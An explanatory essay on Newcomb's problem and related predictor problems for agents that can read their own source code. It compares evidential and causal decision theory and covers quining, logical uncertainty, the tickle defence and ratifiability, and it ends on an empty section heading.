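# Can an agent that reads its own source code prepare for being predicted?

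## What is a predictor problem, and what counts as preparing for one?

A predictor problem is a decision problem in which a predictor, which may be a person or a program, forecasts an agent's choice and sets the payoffs by that forecast before the agent acts. Decision theorists, who study how an agent ought to choose given its beliefs and aims, have argued about such problems since 1969. For most of that time they had human agents in mind, and nobody can forecast human choices very well. But anyone who has a program's source code, the text that determines what it does, can run a copy in advance to see what it will choose. The program can have that text too, which seems to give it an advantage that no human has. It could read the text to learn about itself, or replace the text with something better before the predictor sees it.

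### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the standard predictor problem, and the philosopher Robert Nozick first published it in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or take both (two-boxing). A predictor examined the agent earlier and put the million in the opaque box only if it expected one-boxing. The agent knows all of this except what the predictor expected.

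| | Predictor expected one-boxing | Predictor expected two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Agent one-boxes | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent two-boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The argument for two-boxing is that the money is already in the opaque box or it isn't, and in either case the agent who takes both boxes leaves with $1,000 more. Philosophers call this a dominance argument, because one act beats the other in every possible state of the world. The argument for one-boxing is that it has the higher expected value. If the predictor is right nine times in ten, one-boxers collect $900,000 on average and two-boxers $101,000. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey of professional philosophers, 39.0 per cent favoured two boxes and 31.2 per cent favoured one.

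Many readers who wrote to Scientific American (1974) about Newcomb's problem thought the dominance argument was flawed because it assumes that the state of the box is probabilistically independent of the act. They said the two are clearly correlated, since the box is more likely to be full when the agent one-boxes. A two-boxer can accept the correlation and reply that only causal independence matters, since the agent's choice doesn't change what is in the boxes. The two sides disagree about which kind of independence should matter to a chooser, and each has developed its answer into a general theory.

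### Two formulas and a threshold

Evidential decision theory (EDT) tells an agent to pick the act that would be the best news. Causal decision theory (CDT) tells it to pick the act with the best effects. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, writes the two rules in the notation of statistics, where E stands for an expected value and U for the payoff:

- EDT: choose the act *a* that maximises E(U | act = *a*)
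- CDT: choose the act *a* that maximises E(U(*a*))

The first expression is a conditional average, the payoff to expect on learning that the agent did *a*. In the second, U(*a*) is the payoff that would follow if an outside intervention set the act to *a* without changing anything the act does not cause.

In Newcomb's problem, let *q* be the agent's probability that the opaque box is full. Under CDT, one-boxing is worth *q* × $1,000,000 and two-boxing is worth *q* × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Because the agent's choice does not causally affect the box's contents, *q* is the same in both cases, and two-boxing is worth $1,000 more for any *q*.

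Under EDT the probability of a full box changes with the act. *Evidential Decision Theory via Partial Markov Categories* (2023) contains a version of the calculation as a program a few lines long. It draws an act and a forecast, keeps only the cases in which they agree, keeps among those only the cases that contain the act under evaluation, and returns the payoff. The best act by this reckoning is one-boxing. That program has a perfect predictor built in, but EDT does not need one. Let *R* be the probability that the forecast is right, the same for both acts. One-boxing then has the higher conditional value when

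*R* × 1,000,000 > (1 − *R*) × 1,000,000 + 1,000

which rearranges to 2*R* × 1,000,000 > 1,001,000, or *R* > 0.5005. With a small prize *x* and a large prize *z* the threshold is 1/2 + *x*/2*z*, so even if the million were only ten times the visible sum, an accuracy above 0.55 would do.

A predictor slightly more accurate than a coin toss is therefore enough to make the two theories recommend different choices. Nozick, however, thought the puzzle needed a predictor who was almost certain to be right, and presumed that at an accuracy of 0.6 everyone would take both boxes. The statistician Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, believes that Nozick was mistaken about what people would do, and lists several later philosophers who set the predictor's accuracy at 90 or 95 per cent. Soares and Fallenstein (2015) write in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* that programmers who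 can forecast their own system's choice with 90 per cent accuracy can already place it in a problem of this kind.

The derivation holds only if *R* is the agent's own probability that the forecast is right, given its act and everything else it knows. The predictor's success rate with other people is not enough. In an example Neal borrows from Viger, Hefer and Viger, an oracle who is right 99 per cent of the time asks a contestant only whether she studies philosophy at graduate level. She does, and her classmates scoff at anyone who takes one box. Before deciding, she can work out that the oracle expected her to take both boxes and left the opaque one empty. Taking one box would then give her no evidence that the million is there, so an EDT agent in her place takes both boxes, as a CDT agent does. An agent's knowledge about itself can thus remove the correlation that the case for one-boxing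 depends on, and an agent that can read its own source code can learn a great deal about itself.

### The same problem for a program

The agent is a program A that outputs either "one-box" or "two-box". Both A and the predictor have A's source code. A receives $1,000 if it outputs "two-box" and, separately, $1,000,000 if the predictor expected it to output "one-box". The payoff doesn't depend on how A arrives at its output. Eliezer Yudkowsky stresses this feature of the original problem in his essay *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality*, in reply to the complaint that the predictor rewards irrational people. He argues that it rewards anyone it expects to take one box, whatever their reasoning.

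The predictor could predict A by running it. David Lewis, one of the founders of CDT, regarded simulation as the model case of prediction. Neal doubts that anyone could simulate a human being perfectly even in principle, since quantum physics rules out an exact copy of a physical state, but digital computers are designed to allow exact copying. If A deliberates in a wholly artificial environment with no input from outside, the predictor can run a duplicate on a faster machine and have a perfect forecast before A starts. Neal thinks that an agent who cannot tell whether it is the duplicate has a causal reason to one-box. A program that consulted a physical source of randomness would make the forecast unreliable. Nozick dealt with this case by stipulating that the predictor leaves the opaque box empty if it expects the agent to randomise.

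The predictor could also prove something about A without running it. Suppose the first line of A returns "one-box" on every input. Anyone who reads the code can tell what A will do in every situation, whereas a test run shows only what A does in the situation the predictor staged. Soares and Fallenstein describe a researcher who reasons this way, deducing from an agent's original code that the agent would later rewrite itself.

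The predictor could instead rely on statistical patterns and ignore how the code works. In Neal's account of how this might work with people, the predictor sorts them into categories, records how often the members of each category have one-boxed, and predicts the more common choice. Programs could be sorted by developer, version or past behaviour. Such predictions can be more than 0.5005 accurate and still be far from perfect.

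When a predictor runs an agent's code or proves a theorem about it, the forecast and the agent's choice follow from the same computation, so they can differ only if the predictor makes a mistake. This relation is called logical dependence, and it holds even though neither the forecast nor the choice causes the other. A statistical predictor's forecast matches the agent's choice because the two share causes, such as schooling for a person or a shared developer for a program, and the match may fail for an unusual agent. Neal, who defends CDT throughout, argues that two-boxing is right against a statistical predictor. He also warns that the correct decision for an AI may differ from that for a human being, and treats the human case as the standard one.

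### When the rewrite happens

The predictor first reads the code and later sets the payoffs. An agent that can rewrite itself may do so before, between or after these two events.

| When the agent rewrites itself | Code the predictor has read | What the rewrite can cause |
|---|---|---|
| Before the predictor reads the code | The new code | The forecast, the payoffs and the act |
| After the reading, before the predictor sets the payoffs | The old code | The act, and the forecast only if the predictor looks again |
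| After the predictor has set the payoffs | The old code | The act alone |

Rewriting itself after the predictor has read its code is not necessarily wasted effort for an agent, because the predictor is trying to forecast what the agent will do, whichever code is running by then. A good predictor that has the old code must work out whether that code will replace itself, and with what. Soares and Fallenstein describe a blackmail case set after the reading but before the payoffs are fixed, in which the blackmailer does make this calculation. The old code then determines both the forecast and the rewrite, and decision theorists disagree over whether the agent should reason as if its decision to rewrite influenced the forecast.

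An agent has little reason to rewrite itself once the box is sealed. Turning itself into a one-boxer at that point is a roundabout way to one-box, and a CDT agent will see no more reason to do that than to one-box directly.

### Writing a program for the predictor to read

In the programmer's version of the problem, a person writes a program and gives it to the predictor, who inspects it and either fills the opaque box or leaves it empty. The program then chooses, and the programmer keeps the winnings. Someone who would take both boxes in Nozick's story can write a one-boxing program here without contradiction, because the act being evaluated is now writing the program, which comes before the prediction and causes it. Under CDT's formula, a one-boxing program is worth *R* × 1,000,000 to its author, and a two-boxing program is worth (1 − *R*) × 1,000,000 + 1,000. These are the same values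 EDT gives, so one-boxing is again worth more when *R* is above 0.5005.

Sjölander reaches the same result for Newcomb's problem using a causal diagram in which the agent's decision theory affects the forecast but the act does not. He asks which theory a policy-maker should instil in a whole population. Let Δ be the amount by which instilling CDT instead of EDT raises the probability that the predictor expects two-boxing. A population of CDT agents does better only if Δ is smaller than the ratio of the small prize to the large one, which is 0.001 with the usual payoffs. If the predictor has the same accuracy *R* for both kinds of agent, Δ equals 2*R* − 1, so EDT agents do better exactly when *R* exceeds 0.5005. If the agent's theory does not affect the forecast, CDT agents get $1,000 more.

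So the choice depends a good deal on what the chooser treats as open to change. When a CDT agent faces the boxes, it considers changing only its act, not anything that led to the act. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) attributes the trouble to the agent's causal model of the problem, which leaves out the agent's own decision function. The programmer's model includes that function because the programmer is writing it.

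Timing also matters to the programmer. Soares and Fallenstein consider a program that will play a Prisoner's Dilemma against an exact copy of itself. In this game, each player gains by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. A programmer who writes the code before it is copied should make it cooperate, while one who can alter only one of the programs after the copying should make that program defect.

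The philosopher James Joyce says, in a passage that Yudkowsky quotes, that a two-boxer's willingness to write a one-boxing program does not count against two-boxing. Joyce imagines a two-boxer called Rachel, who admits that she would have been better off as the type of person who refuses the sure thousand. She wishes she had the options such people get, but says that with the options she actually has, taking the thousand is still right. Yudkowsky finds this position untenable because all Rachel envies in the other person is a choice that she could make too. Joyce's defence is coherent, though it commits him to saying that a rational agent may have good reason to wish it were disposed to choose otherwise. The dispute affects what a program should do once it faces the boxes, but not what a programmer should write, since both sides would write the same program.

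### Two senses of "prepare"

An agent that has its own source code might read it to prepare for being predicted. It might hope to learn, for example, which act it is about to choose or what the predictor must have concluded. Reading the code helps only if the agent then chooses better than it would have otherwise, and it is not obvious what the code could teach it. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) describes an agent whose opponent has identical source code. The agent knows that both will follow the same policy, or rule from observations to actions, but it can find out what the policy does only by deciding.

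The other sense of "prepare" is self-modification, in which the agent replaces its own decision procedure. People attempt something similar when they make resolutions, but they waver. Yudkowsky describes free access to one's own source code as an easy way to precommit. He notes that even causal decision theorists favour precommitting to one box if they can do so before the predictor examines them, because the commitment then causes the predictor to fill the box. He concludes that an AI that would otherwise two-box will rewrite itself to one-box if it considers in time that it might face the problem.

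That conclusion assumes that the agent expects to face Newcomb's problem, that the new code is still in effect when the agent chooses, and that the predictor reads the new code or can predict it from the old. The first assumption is the most generous, because an agent may expect to meet a predictor without knowing what it will reward. An instruction to take one box is then of little use. The agent would have to become one that does well in such problems generally. Yudkowsky asserts in his essay that one can formally specify such an agent, but he does not give the specification there.

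## Does having its own source code tell an agent what it will choose?

A program can have a complete copy of its own source code and still not know what it will output. Getting the copy is the easy part, since the program can often read the file that contains it. A program without access to files can carry the text inside itself, although this looks impossible because a full quoted copy of the program would also have to contain a copy of that copy, and so on.

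### How a program can contain its own code

The solution is to store the text once and use it twice. In the program below, fill(X, Y) replaces the box in text X with text Y, enclosed in quotation marks.

```
T = "T = □ ; S = fill(T, T) ; return decide(S)"
S = fill(T, T)
return decide(S)
```

The first line stores a template with a gap in it, and the second puts the template into its own gap. The result, S, is the text of all three lines, with semicolons in place of line breaks. The third line passes S to a procedure called decide, which can use it in any way. If decide only prints S, the program is a quine, a program that prints its own text. The template can also include the definitions of fill and decide, so that S is the complete program text.

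The logician Stephen Kleene proved the general result, his recursion theorem, in 1938. For every computable function f(p, x), there is a program e whose output on any input x is f(e, x). So for any procedure that works on a program's text, some program carries out that procedure on its own text. An agent's designer can therefore always include the line "let S be my own source code". *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) surveys the problems facing agents that are part of the world they reason about. It uses quining to let an agent and its universe, each a few lines of code, refer to each other.

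### From the code to the output

An agent could try to find out what it will choose by running its own source code, S. Suppose program A starts by simulating S on the problem in front of it and chooses only after the simulation finishes. The simulated program also starts by simulating S, as does the program inside that simulation, and so on, so A never chooses. A time limit doesn't help. If A finishes in *n* steps, a step-by-step simulation of its whole run takes at least *n* steps, and A needs at least one more to use the result, which contradicts the assumption that it finishes in *n*.

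Two programs can keep each other from finishing in the same way. Demski and Garrabrant note that if two agents each run the other to see what it does, neither ever stops. So a predictor that works by running A will get no forecast if A begins by running the predictor.

Simulation isn't the only method, of course. A program whose first line returns "one-box" can prove what it will do as easily as an outside reader can. But no method works for every program. Take program C:

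```
S = own source code
p = predict(S)
if p = "one-box": return "two-box"
else: return "one-box"
```

C two-boxes if predict returns "one-box" and one-boxes if predict returns "two-box". If predict runs forever, it produces no forecast and C never acts. Any procedure a programmer puts in place of predict will fail on the contrarian program built around it.

The standard proof that the halting problem is unsolvable uses the same construction. The halting problem is to write a program that can tell whether any given program eventually stops. If such a program existed, someone could write a second program that uses the first to predict its own behavior, then loops forever if the answer is "stops" and stops if the answer is "loops". Either answer would be wrong, so the first program cannot exist.

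These results limit general methods but do not make any particular agent unpredictable. Anyone else can predict C by running it, if `predict` finishes. C defeats only the forecast it obtains for itself. Demski and Garrabrant conclude that if an agent resolves to do the opposite of any prediction it hears, the predictor either is inaccurate or does not share its prediction. In Newcomb's problem the predictor does not share its forecast, so such an agent can act on its resolution only if it can work out the forecast. *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) formulates a broader claim, that one cannot always predict a free agent, even with full information about the agent and its situation, and even if the agent doesn't choose at random. For programs, C supports this claim only where the agent has access to the forecast.

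### Knowing the code without knowing what follows from it

A knows the laws of logic and every line of its code, which together determine what it will return, but until it finishes computing, it hasn't worked out what that is. Similarly, someone can know the rules of multiplication without having multiplied two particular long numbers. This uncertainty about the consequences of what one already knows is called logical uncertainty.

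Demski and Garrabrant explain that, in standard probability theory, a probability distribution gives probability 1 to every logical truth, a property they call logical omniscience. An ideal Bayesian agent that knows its own code and inputs should therefore already know its own action if the code is deterministic, but no real program is logically omniscient.

It is hard for an agent to assign sensible probabilities without knowing every logical consequence of its beliefs. Gödel's first incompleteness theorem implies that no computable assignment of probabilities is consistent with a sufficiently rich mathematical theory. An agent could start from an inconsistent assignment and update on each theorem as it is proved, but Demski and Garrabrant report that the resulting beliefs swing wildly and never settle on reasonable estimates. Garrabrant and colleagues' 2016 theory of logical induction sets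 a lower standard. Roughly, it protects an agent's beliefs only against losing bets that an opponent could compute quickly. With a method like this, A might give probability 0.7 to "A returns one-box" while still working on its choice.

### May a deliberating agent assign probabilities to its own acts?

Philosophers have argued since at least 1977 about whether it makes sense for an agent to assign probabilities to its own choices. That year, Wolfgang Spohn wrote that probably anyone would find it absurd to have subjective probabilities for things under one's own control. Isaac Levi agreed, and the thesis is named after his slogan, "deliberation crowds out prediction".

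Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, bases his argument on the practice of measuring a degree of belief by the price an agent would pay for a bet. Suppose an agent prefers one-boxing to two-boxing, and someone offers it a ticket that pays $100 if it one-boxes. The agent should pay anything up to $100, because it can buy the ticket and then one-box. If the price measures belief, the agent is certain that it will one-box. Levi concludes that two-boxing is then no longer a serious possibility, and so no longer an option. The same reasoning eliminates every act the agent would reject, so a theory of rational choice has nothing left to rule out. He grants that an agent could consistently assign probabilities to its acts if it did not use them to calculate expected values, but he thinks they would then be useless to it.

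*Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction* (Liu and Price, 2019) uses a small calculation to illustrate the problem with using bets to measure an agent's probabilities for its own choices. An agent is considering a gamble G with expected value EU(G), and someone adds a side bet that pays γ if the agent accepts G and δ if it declines. Accepting both is worth γ + EU(G), and accepting only the side bet is worth δ. Neither value depends on the agent's probability of accepting G, so its choice cannot reveal that probability.

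Wlodek Rabinowicz argues in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?* (2002) that this shows only that bets are a poor measure of belief when offering a bet changes the probability of the event. The probability may still exist. James Joyce also rejects Levi's thesis. On Liu and Price's reading, he counts as beliefs some of what the betting tradition counts as intentions. But he holds that a rational agent may, while deliberating, ignore any evidence about what it is likely to do, which brings him close to Levi on what such beliefs are for.

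Alan Hájek defends act probabilities without that reservation in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* (2016). An agent that hasn't decided is uncertain what it will do, and probability is our best theory of uncertainty. Onlookers can assign probabilities to its choice, and the agent usually has better evidence than they do. Ruling out probabilities for acts would also rule out probabilities for other events that depend on them. Hájek imagines choosing between a holiday in Italy and one in Iraq, knowing that his wife will worry if and only if he goes to Iraq. If he isn't allowed a probability for going to Iraq, he isn't allowed one for her worrying either.

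Liu and Price (2019), in *Heart of DARCness*, argue that gaps in an agent's opinions are common and harmless. In their example, Miss Marple is 75 per cent sure that the butler did it until she finds new evidence at lunch and walks round the garden to think it over. During the walk she has no settled opinion, although a policeman who missed the evidence may still have one. Liu and Price think an agent is in the same state about its own act while it is deciding.

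In their view, much of the dispute is about words. An agent could carry a phone assistant that keeps a running estimate of what the agent will do, and whether that estimate counts as the agent's own belief depends on how one defines an agent. This is an ordinary design for a program, which can store the estimate from one subroutine while another decides. The substantive question is whether the deciding part should use the estimate. Vavova, in a reply to Hájek, describes the thesis this way, as the view that deliberators should not take predictions of their own acts into account.

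CDT doesn't require a probability for the agent's own choice. In Newcomb's problem, its calculation uses the probability that the opaque box is full, but not the probability of one-boxing. EDT is harder to apply without a probability for the choice, because it uses probabilities conditional on the act, which are usually defined by dividing by the probability of the act.

### Dividing by zero

To evaluate one-boxing, an EDT agent needs

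P(full | one-box) = P(full and one-box) / P(one-box)

If the agent has worked out that it will two-box, both terms on the right are zero, so the fraction is undefined. Soares and Fallenstein regard this as a basic obstacle to stating EDT precisely. In an accurate enough description of a deterministic world, every act except the one the agent will perform has probability zero. One could treat conditional probabilities as basic instead of defining them by division. Frank Ramsey thought that one can have a degree of belief in *q* given *p* without a definite degree of belief in *p*. But the agent would then need another basis for its beliefs about acts it is certain not to perform.

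A common suggestion is that an agent can never be quite certain, because hardware sometimes fails. Soares and Fallenstein answer with a case in which an agent will take the best act only if cosmic rays hit it. To put numbers on it, suppose the left path pays $5 and the right path $10. The agent's code sends it left, and it goes right only if a cosmic ray has damaged its circuits, which costs $100 to repair. If the chance of a strike is ε, then

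E(U | right) = ε × (10 − 100) / ε = −90

The ε cancels, so the right path looks $95 worse than the left however rare cosmic rays are. An EDT agent therefore goes left and misses out on the extra $5. Soares and Fallenstein argue that the conditional probability reflects what could cause the agent to go right, when the agent needed to know what would follow if it did. Adding a little uncertainty gives the formula a value, but that value may be badly wrong. Agents that reason by proof instead of by probability face a similar problem, the spurious proof, in which an act provably leads to a bad result only because the agent doesn't take it.

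An agent could also try every act now and then and learn from the results. Demski and Garrabrant call this epsilon-exploration, and they stress that it works only if the agent can't foresee when it will explore. One way to ensure that is to put the contrarian program to practical use, by having the agent take a different act whenever it becomes too sure of what it is about to do. Over many similar games, such an agent can learn that the right path pays $10, because it will sometimes go right with its circuits intact.

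Exploration still misleads an agent that others can predict. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent applying for a job as a security guard, with an interviewer who can read its source code. The agent might gain from a single random theft, since the interviewer may be unable to foresee it, but it would not get the job if it had a settled habit of stealing. The same thing can happen in Newcomb's problem. A two-boxing program that one-boxes at random once in a thousand rounds will find the opaque box empty when it does, because the predictor expected it to two-box, and so it will learn that one-boxing earns nothing.

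### Agents that learn to predict themselves

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) presents a theory of agents that assign probabilities to their own actions. These agents learn from experience what they will do and don't need access to their source code. The theory extends AIXI, Marcus Hutter's model of an ideal learner, which assigns a probability to every computable environment and plans using the weighted average. AIXI is not part of any environment it considers. The new agents' hypotheses are "universes", each of which gives probabilities for the agent's actions as well as for the inputs it receives. Averaging over universes gives the agent a forecast ρ of its next action and, for each action, a forecast of what it will observe next.

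Such an agent treats its own action as evidence. If *w*(λ) is its current belief in universe λ, taking action *a* changes that belief to

*w*(λ | *a*) = *w*(λ) × λ(*a*) / ρ(*a*)

where λ(*a*) is the probability of *a* in that universe and ρ(*a*) is the average over all of them. Universes that made *a* likely gain weight. The agent works out what it would expect after each action, with beliefs updated in this way, and follows the policy with the highest expected reward. This is EDT applied to a sequence of choices. To keep ρ(*a*) from being zero, Meulemans and colleagues require a "grain of uncertainty", a positive probability for every possible history, which the agent can get by including one universe where everything happens at random. That deals with the division by zero but not with the cosmic ray. If the agent hardly ever takes some act, its estimate of the act's value may come mostly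 from the random universe.

The main example is a Prisoner's Dilemma against an exact copy. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets nothing. Suppose the agent gives equal weight to a universe in which both copies almost always cooperate and one in which both almost always defect. If it cooperates, it becomes nearly certain that it is in the first universe and expects a reward of about 2. If it defects, it expects about 1, so it cooperates. An ordinary agent gives its copy a fixed probability *p* of cooperating, so it expects 2*p* from cooperating and 2*p* + 1 from defecting, and it defects. An evidential reasoner can also cooperate with an inexact copy. If the other player makes the same choice with probability *s*, cooperating is worth 2*s* and defecting is worth 3 − 2*s*, so the evidential reasoner cooperates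 when *s* is above 0.75.

All of this depends on the agent's starting beliefs. Meulemans and colleagues measure how closely those beliefs tie an agent's policy π to its environment ν, which includes the other players, by

log [ *w*(π and ν) / (*w*(π) × *w*(ν)) ]

In the example with two universes, each policy, each environment and each matching pair has probability 1/2, so the ratio is 2 and the tie is one bit. If this measure is zero for every universe, the agent provably behaves exactly like an ordinary one. Under a Solomonoff prior, which gives more weight to universes with shorter descriptions, the tie has been proved to be always positive on average. The proof is a reply to the possible objection that the cooperation was simply built into the setup. A universe whose agents resemble one another takes less text to describe. That is a good reason to expect some similarity, though not necessarily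 enough to make cooperation the better choice in a given game.

If an agent's starting beliefs give some weight to the actual universe, with the agent in it, then with probability 1 its forecasts converge on the true probabilities, including those of its own actions. This condition, called a "grain of truth", is hard to meet when several such agents interact. Each agent's policy depends on its beliefs about the others, so adding agent A's policy to agent B's list of hypotheses changes B's policy, and the new policy may be missing from A's list.

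Meulemans and colleagues avoid this regress with a construction of their own and with an earlier device, the reflective oracle. The oracle answers questions about programs that can consult it, and it answers at random where any definite answer would be false. If program C asked it whether C was more likely to one-box than not, it would answer yes or no with equal probability. C would then one-box half the time, so a forecast of one half would be correct. No ordinary computer can run such a scheme exactly. Demski and Garrabrant point out that agents built on reflective oracles need unlimited processing power and know all the consequences of their beliefs.

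Even here, the forecast of the agent's present act plays little part in the choice. The ideal version of the agent divides by this forecast when it updates, but otherwise ignores it when planning. A simpler version looks one step ahead and uses forecasts of its later acts, which Levi's side of the dispute does not object to.

According to the theory, these agents will settle into what Meulemans and colleagues call a subjective embedded equilibrium. Each agent's policy is then the best response to its own beliefs, including beliefs about how its actions correlate with those of others, and nothing that happens contradicts those beliefs. Meulemans and colleagues prove that agents with a grain of truth come arbitrarily close to such an equilibrium in repeated games. Ordinary Bayesian agents instead approach a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing only its own policy. In a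 single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, this means that both players defect.

The new equilibrium allows twins to cooperate but does not guarantee that they will. An agent's experience tests only its beliefs about the acts it performs. An agent that defects because it wrongly expects its twin to exploit cooperation may never cooperate, and so may never discover its mistake.

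## Does introspection change which choice is best?

An agent that can't work out its choice in advance may still learn what it wants, what it believes, which way it is leaning and which decision rule it uses. In Newcomb's problem, this doesn't matter to a CDT agent, since two-boxing is worth $1,000 more to it whatever it believes about the box, but it may matter a great deal to an EDT agent. An EDT agent gives up the $1,000 because one-boxing would be good news about the box. If it can get the same news by introspection, it has no reason to give up the money.

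### The tickle defence

The argument began with a medical example in which smoking doesn't cause cancer, but a lesion causes both cancer and a tendency to smoke. Nearly everyone agrees that a person who believes this and enjoys smoking should smoke. EDT seems to forbid it, because smoking is evidence of the lesion. Defenders of EDT reply that the lesion works by producing a craving, or "tickle", which the smoker can feel before she decides. Once she has noticed the craving, smoking gives her no further evidence that she has the lesion.

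The philosopher Ellery Eells extended this defence to decision problems generally in the early 1980s. According to Huttegger's *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* (2023), Eells assumed that the forecast and the choice have a common cause, and that this cause can affect a rational agent's choice only through the agent's beliefs and desires. An agent that knows its own beliefs and desires therefore learns nothing more about the forecast from its choice. Eells called this self-knowledge a metatickle.

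Suppose half the programs in a batch lean towards one-boxing and half towards two-boxing, and each follows its leaning nine times in ten. The predictor reads the leaning from a variable in each program's memory and fills the box for those that lean towards one-boxing. An EDT program can read the same variable.

| What the program knows | Value of one-boxing | Value of two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about its leaning | $900,000 | $101,000 |
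| It leans towards one-boxing | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| It leans towards two-boxing | $0 | $1,000 |

Once the program has read the variable, two-boxing is better by $1,000 whatever the variable contains, and EDT agrees with CDT.

But EDT switches to two-boxing only if the program misreads its own leaning less than about once in 9,000 times. EDT favours one-boxing whenever the probability of a full box is more than 0.001 higher given one-boxing than given two-boxing. Suppose the program's reading is right 99 per cent of the time, and it reads "one-boxing". The probability of a full box is then 0.999 if it one-boxes and 0.917 if it two-boxes, so one-boxing still has an expected payoff about $81,000 higher.

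David Lewis made a related objection. He accepted that a fully rational agent with complete self-knowledge never faces a Newcomb problem, but pointed out that a partly rational agent may be unable to tell, before it acts, how strong its beliefs and desires are. Huttegger replies that he is comparing the best versions of two theories, and that CDT is also demanding, because an agent must identify every relevant causal relationship. Lewis's objection is strongest for people, because a program can copy a variable from its memory without error.

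An EDT program might prefer not to read the variable. Before reading it, the program expects $900,000 from one-boxing. If it reads the variable, it will two-box whatever its value, for an average of $501,000. The program would therefore pay up to $399,000 to leave the variable unread, provided that the decision to read it is not itself a sign of the program's leaning.

Neal discusses a dispute over a similar case, in which a gene explains the predictor's success and a test can reveal which variant the agent has. John Pollock argued that since the agent should two-box after either result, it should two-box without taking the test. Arif Ahmed, who defends EDT, replied that the agent faces a different problem before the test, because its act is a symptom of what is in the box only at that point. Neal sides with Pollock. Ahmed's position is consistent, but it gives an EDT agent a reason to avoid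 free information about itself.

### Does reading the code settle the matter?

There is a general condition behind the tickle defence. In a causal diagram, arrows lead into the agent's act from whatever directly causes it. To evaluate an act, CDT cuts those arrows and EDT leaves them in place. Cutting them makes no difference if the agent already knows the state of every direct cause, because it could learn nothing about them from its act. If Z stands for all the direct causes, then

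E(U(*a*) | Z) = E(U | act = *a*, Z)

The left side is CDT's value for the act and the right side is EDT's. The two theories can therefore disagree only if the agent hasn't observed some cause of its own decision. Even then they may agree, because disagreement also requires the unobserved cause to be connected to the payoff by a route that doesn't pass through the act.

The only direct causes of a deterministic program's output are its code, memory and input, so a program that can read all three has observed everything that determines its choice. It seems to meet the condition perfectly, but the right side of the equation is undefined for every act except the one it will perform, as in the earlier cases of division by zero. This is because the equation holds only for acts that have a positive probability given Z, and here Z determines the act.

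A real program avoids that problem because it hasn't worked out what its code implies, so it knows Z but is still unsure of its output. If the predictor has run the same code, the program is unsure of the forecast for the same reason, but it knows that the forecast will match its output. One-boxing would therefore still be evidence about what is in the box, even though the program has read all of its code.

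An ordinary causal diagram leaves out this connection because it treats two effects of a known cause as independent unless something else links them. One could add a node for "what this code returns", with arrows to both the forecast and the act. Reading the code wouldn't reveal that node's state, since the program has to finish deciding first. The agent would then have an unobserved cause, and the condition would correctly allow EDT and CDT to disagree.

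### Deciding and then reconsidering

In 1983 Richard Jeffrey, who gave EDT its standard form, added a test meant to use this last piece of knowledge. An act is ratifiable if, assuming the agent has finally decided on it, performing it has at least as high an expected value as performing any other act. The test depends on the possibility that an agent decides on one act and performs another by mistake. Suppose the predictor forecasts the decision with 90 per cent accuracy and cannot foresee such a mistake.

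| | Performs one-boxing | Performs two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Has decided to one-box | $900,000 | $901,000 |
| Has decided to two-box | $100,000 | $101,000 |

An agent that has decided to one-box would do better to take both boxes, so one-boxing is not ratifiable. Jeffrey's rule recommends two-boxing, which is ratifiable.

For a program, a slip would be a hardware fault between the end of the computation and the output. A predictor that runs the code elsewhere won't foresee the fault, so the table applies. But only a program that malfunctions can get the $901,000 in the top row, and a program can't choose to malfunction. If it planned to decide on one box and then take both, a predictor running its code would detect the plan.

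Another difficulty with the rule is that some problems contain no ratifiable act. If a predictor puts $1,000 in whichever of two boxes it expects the agent to leave behind, the agent will always want to switch after deciding. Soares and Fallenstein describe Jeffrey's and Eells's proposals as attempts to let an EDT agent reconsider once it knows what it would otherwise have done, and judge such attempts largely unsuccessful.

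### Deliberation as a process

Eells and Jeffrey assumed that an agent reaches full self-knowledge by the end of its deliberation. Brian Skyrms asked whether it would. In his model, the agent keeps revising its probability *x* of two-boxing. Let *g* be the probability of a full box given one-boxing minus the probability given two-boxing. While *g* is above 0.001, one-boxing has the higher evidential value and *x* falls, and when *g* is below 0.001, *x* rises.

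If thinking about the problem leaves *g* unchanged, the agent ends up one-boxing. Skyrms instead represented the metatickle by letting *g* shrink to zero as the agent becomes certain of either act. For example, if *g* = 3.2*x*(1 − *x*), then *g* is 0.8 when the agent is undecided. An agent that starts there moves towards one-boxing, and *g* falls as it grows more confident. It stops at *x* = 0.0003, where the two acts have equal value and any more confidence in one-boxing would make two-boxing look better. Only an agent that starts out more than 99.97 per cent sure of two-boxing becomes certain that it will two-box. So in this model the tickle defence fails for nearly every starting point, and the agent ends up almost sure that it will one-box.

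Eells answered that an agent under pressure to act will not stay undecided. Huttegger objects that the outcome then depends on the agent's impatience, which is not one of the preferences EDT works with, and that Eells's answer therefore amounts to a new decision theory. Huttegger instead lets *g* keep shrinking for as long as the agent deliberates, whatever the value of *x*. If *g* starts at 0.8 and halves with each round of reflection, it drops below 0.001 in the tenth round. The agent may lean increasingly towards one-boxing until then, but afterwards two-boxing has the higher value and *x* climbs to 1.

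Huttegger argues that a rational agent has no reason to stop where Skyrms's agent does. The two acts have equal value at that point, but the act and the contents of the box are still correlated, so there may be more to learn. The stopping point is also unstable, since even a slight further fall in *g* moves the agent towards two-boxing. These are good reasons to prefer his model to Skyrms's, but they don't show that *g* must keep falling. He assumes that it does, to express Eells's idea that reflection uncovers whatever the act could reveal, and he accepts that it sometimes won't. An agent may believe that the predictor knows more about how the agent makes decisions than the agent could find out by reflecting.

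In his view, such an agent lacks "integrity", meaning that it believes something besides its beliefs, its desires and the decision rule it accepts influences its choice. He thinks this position is uncomfortable for CDT agents too. They would still two-box, but without believing that their reasons fully explain their choice.

### Predictors that compute the final choice

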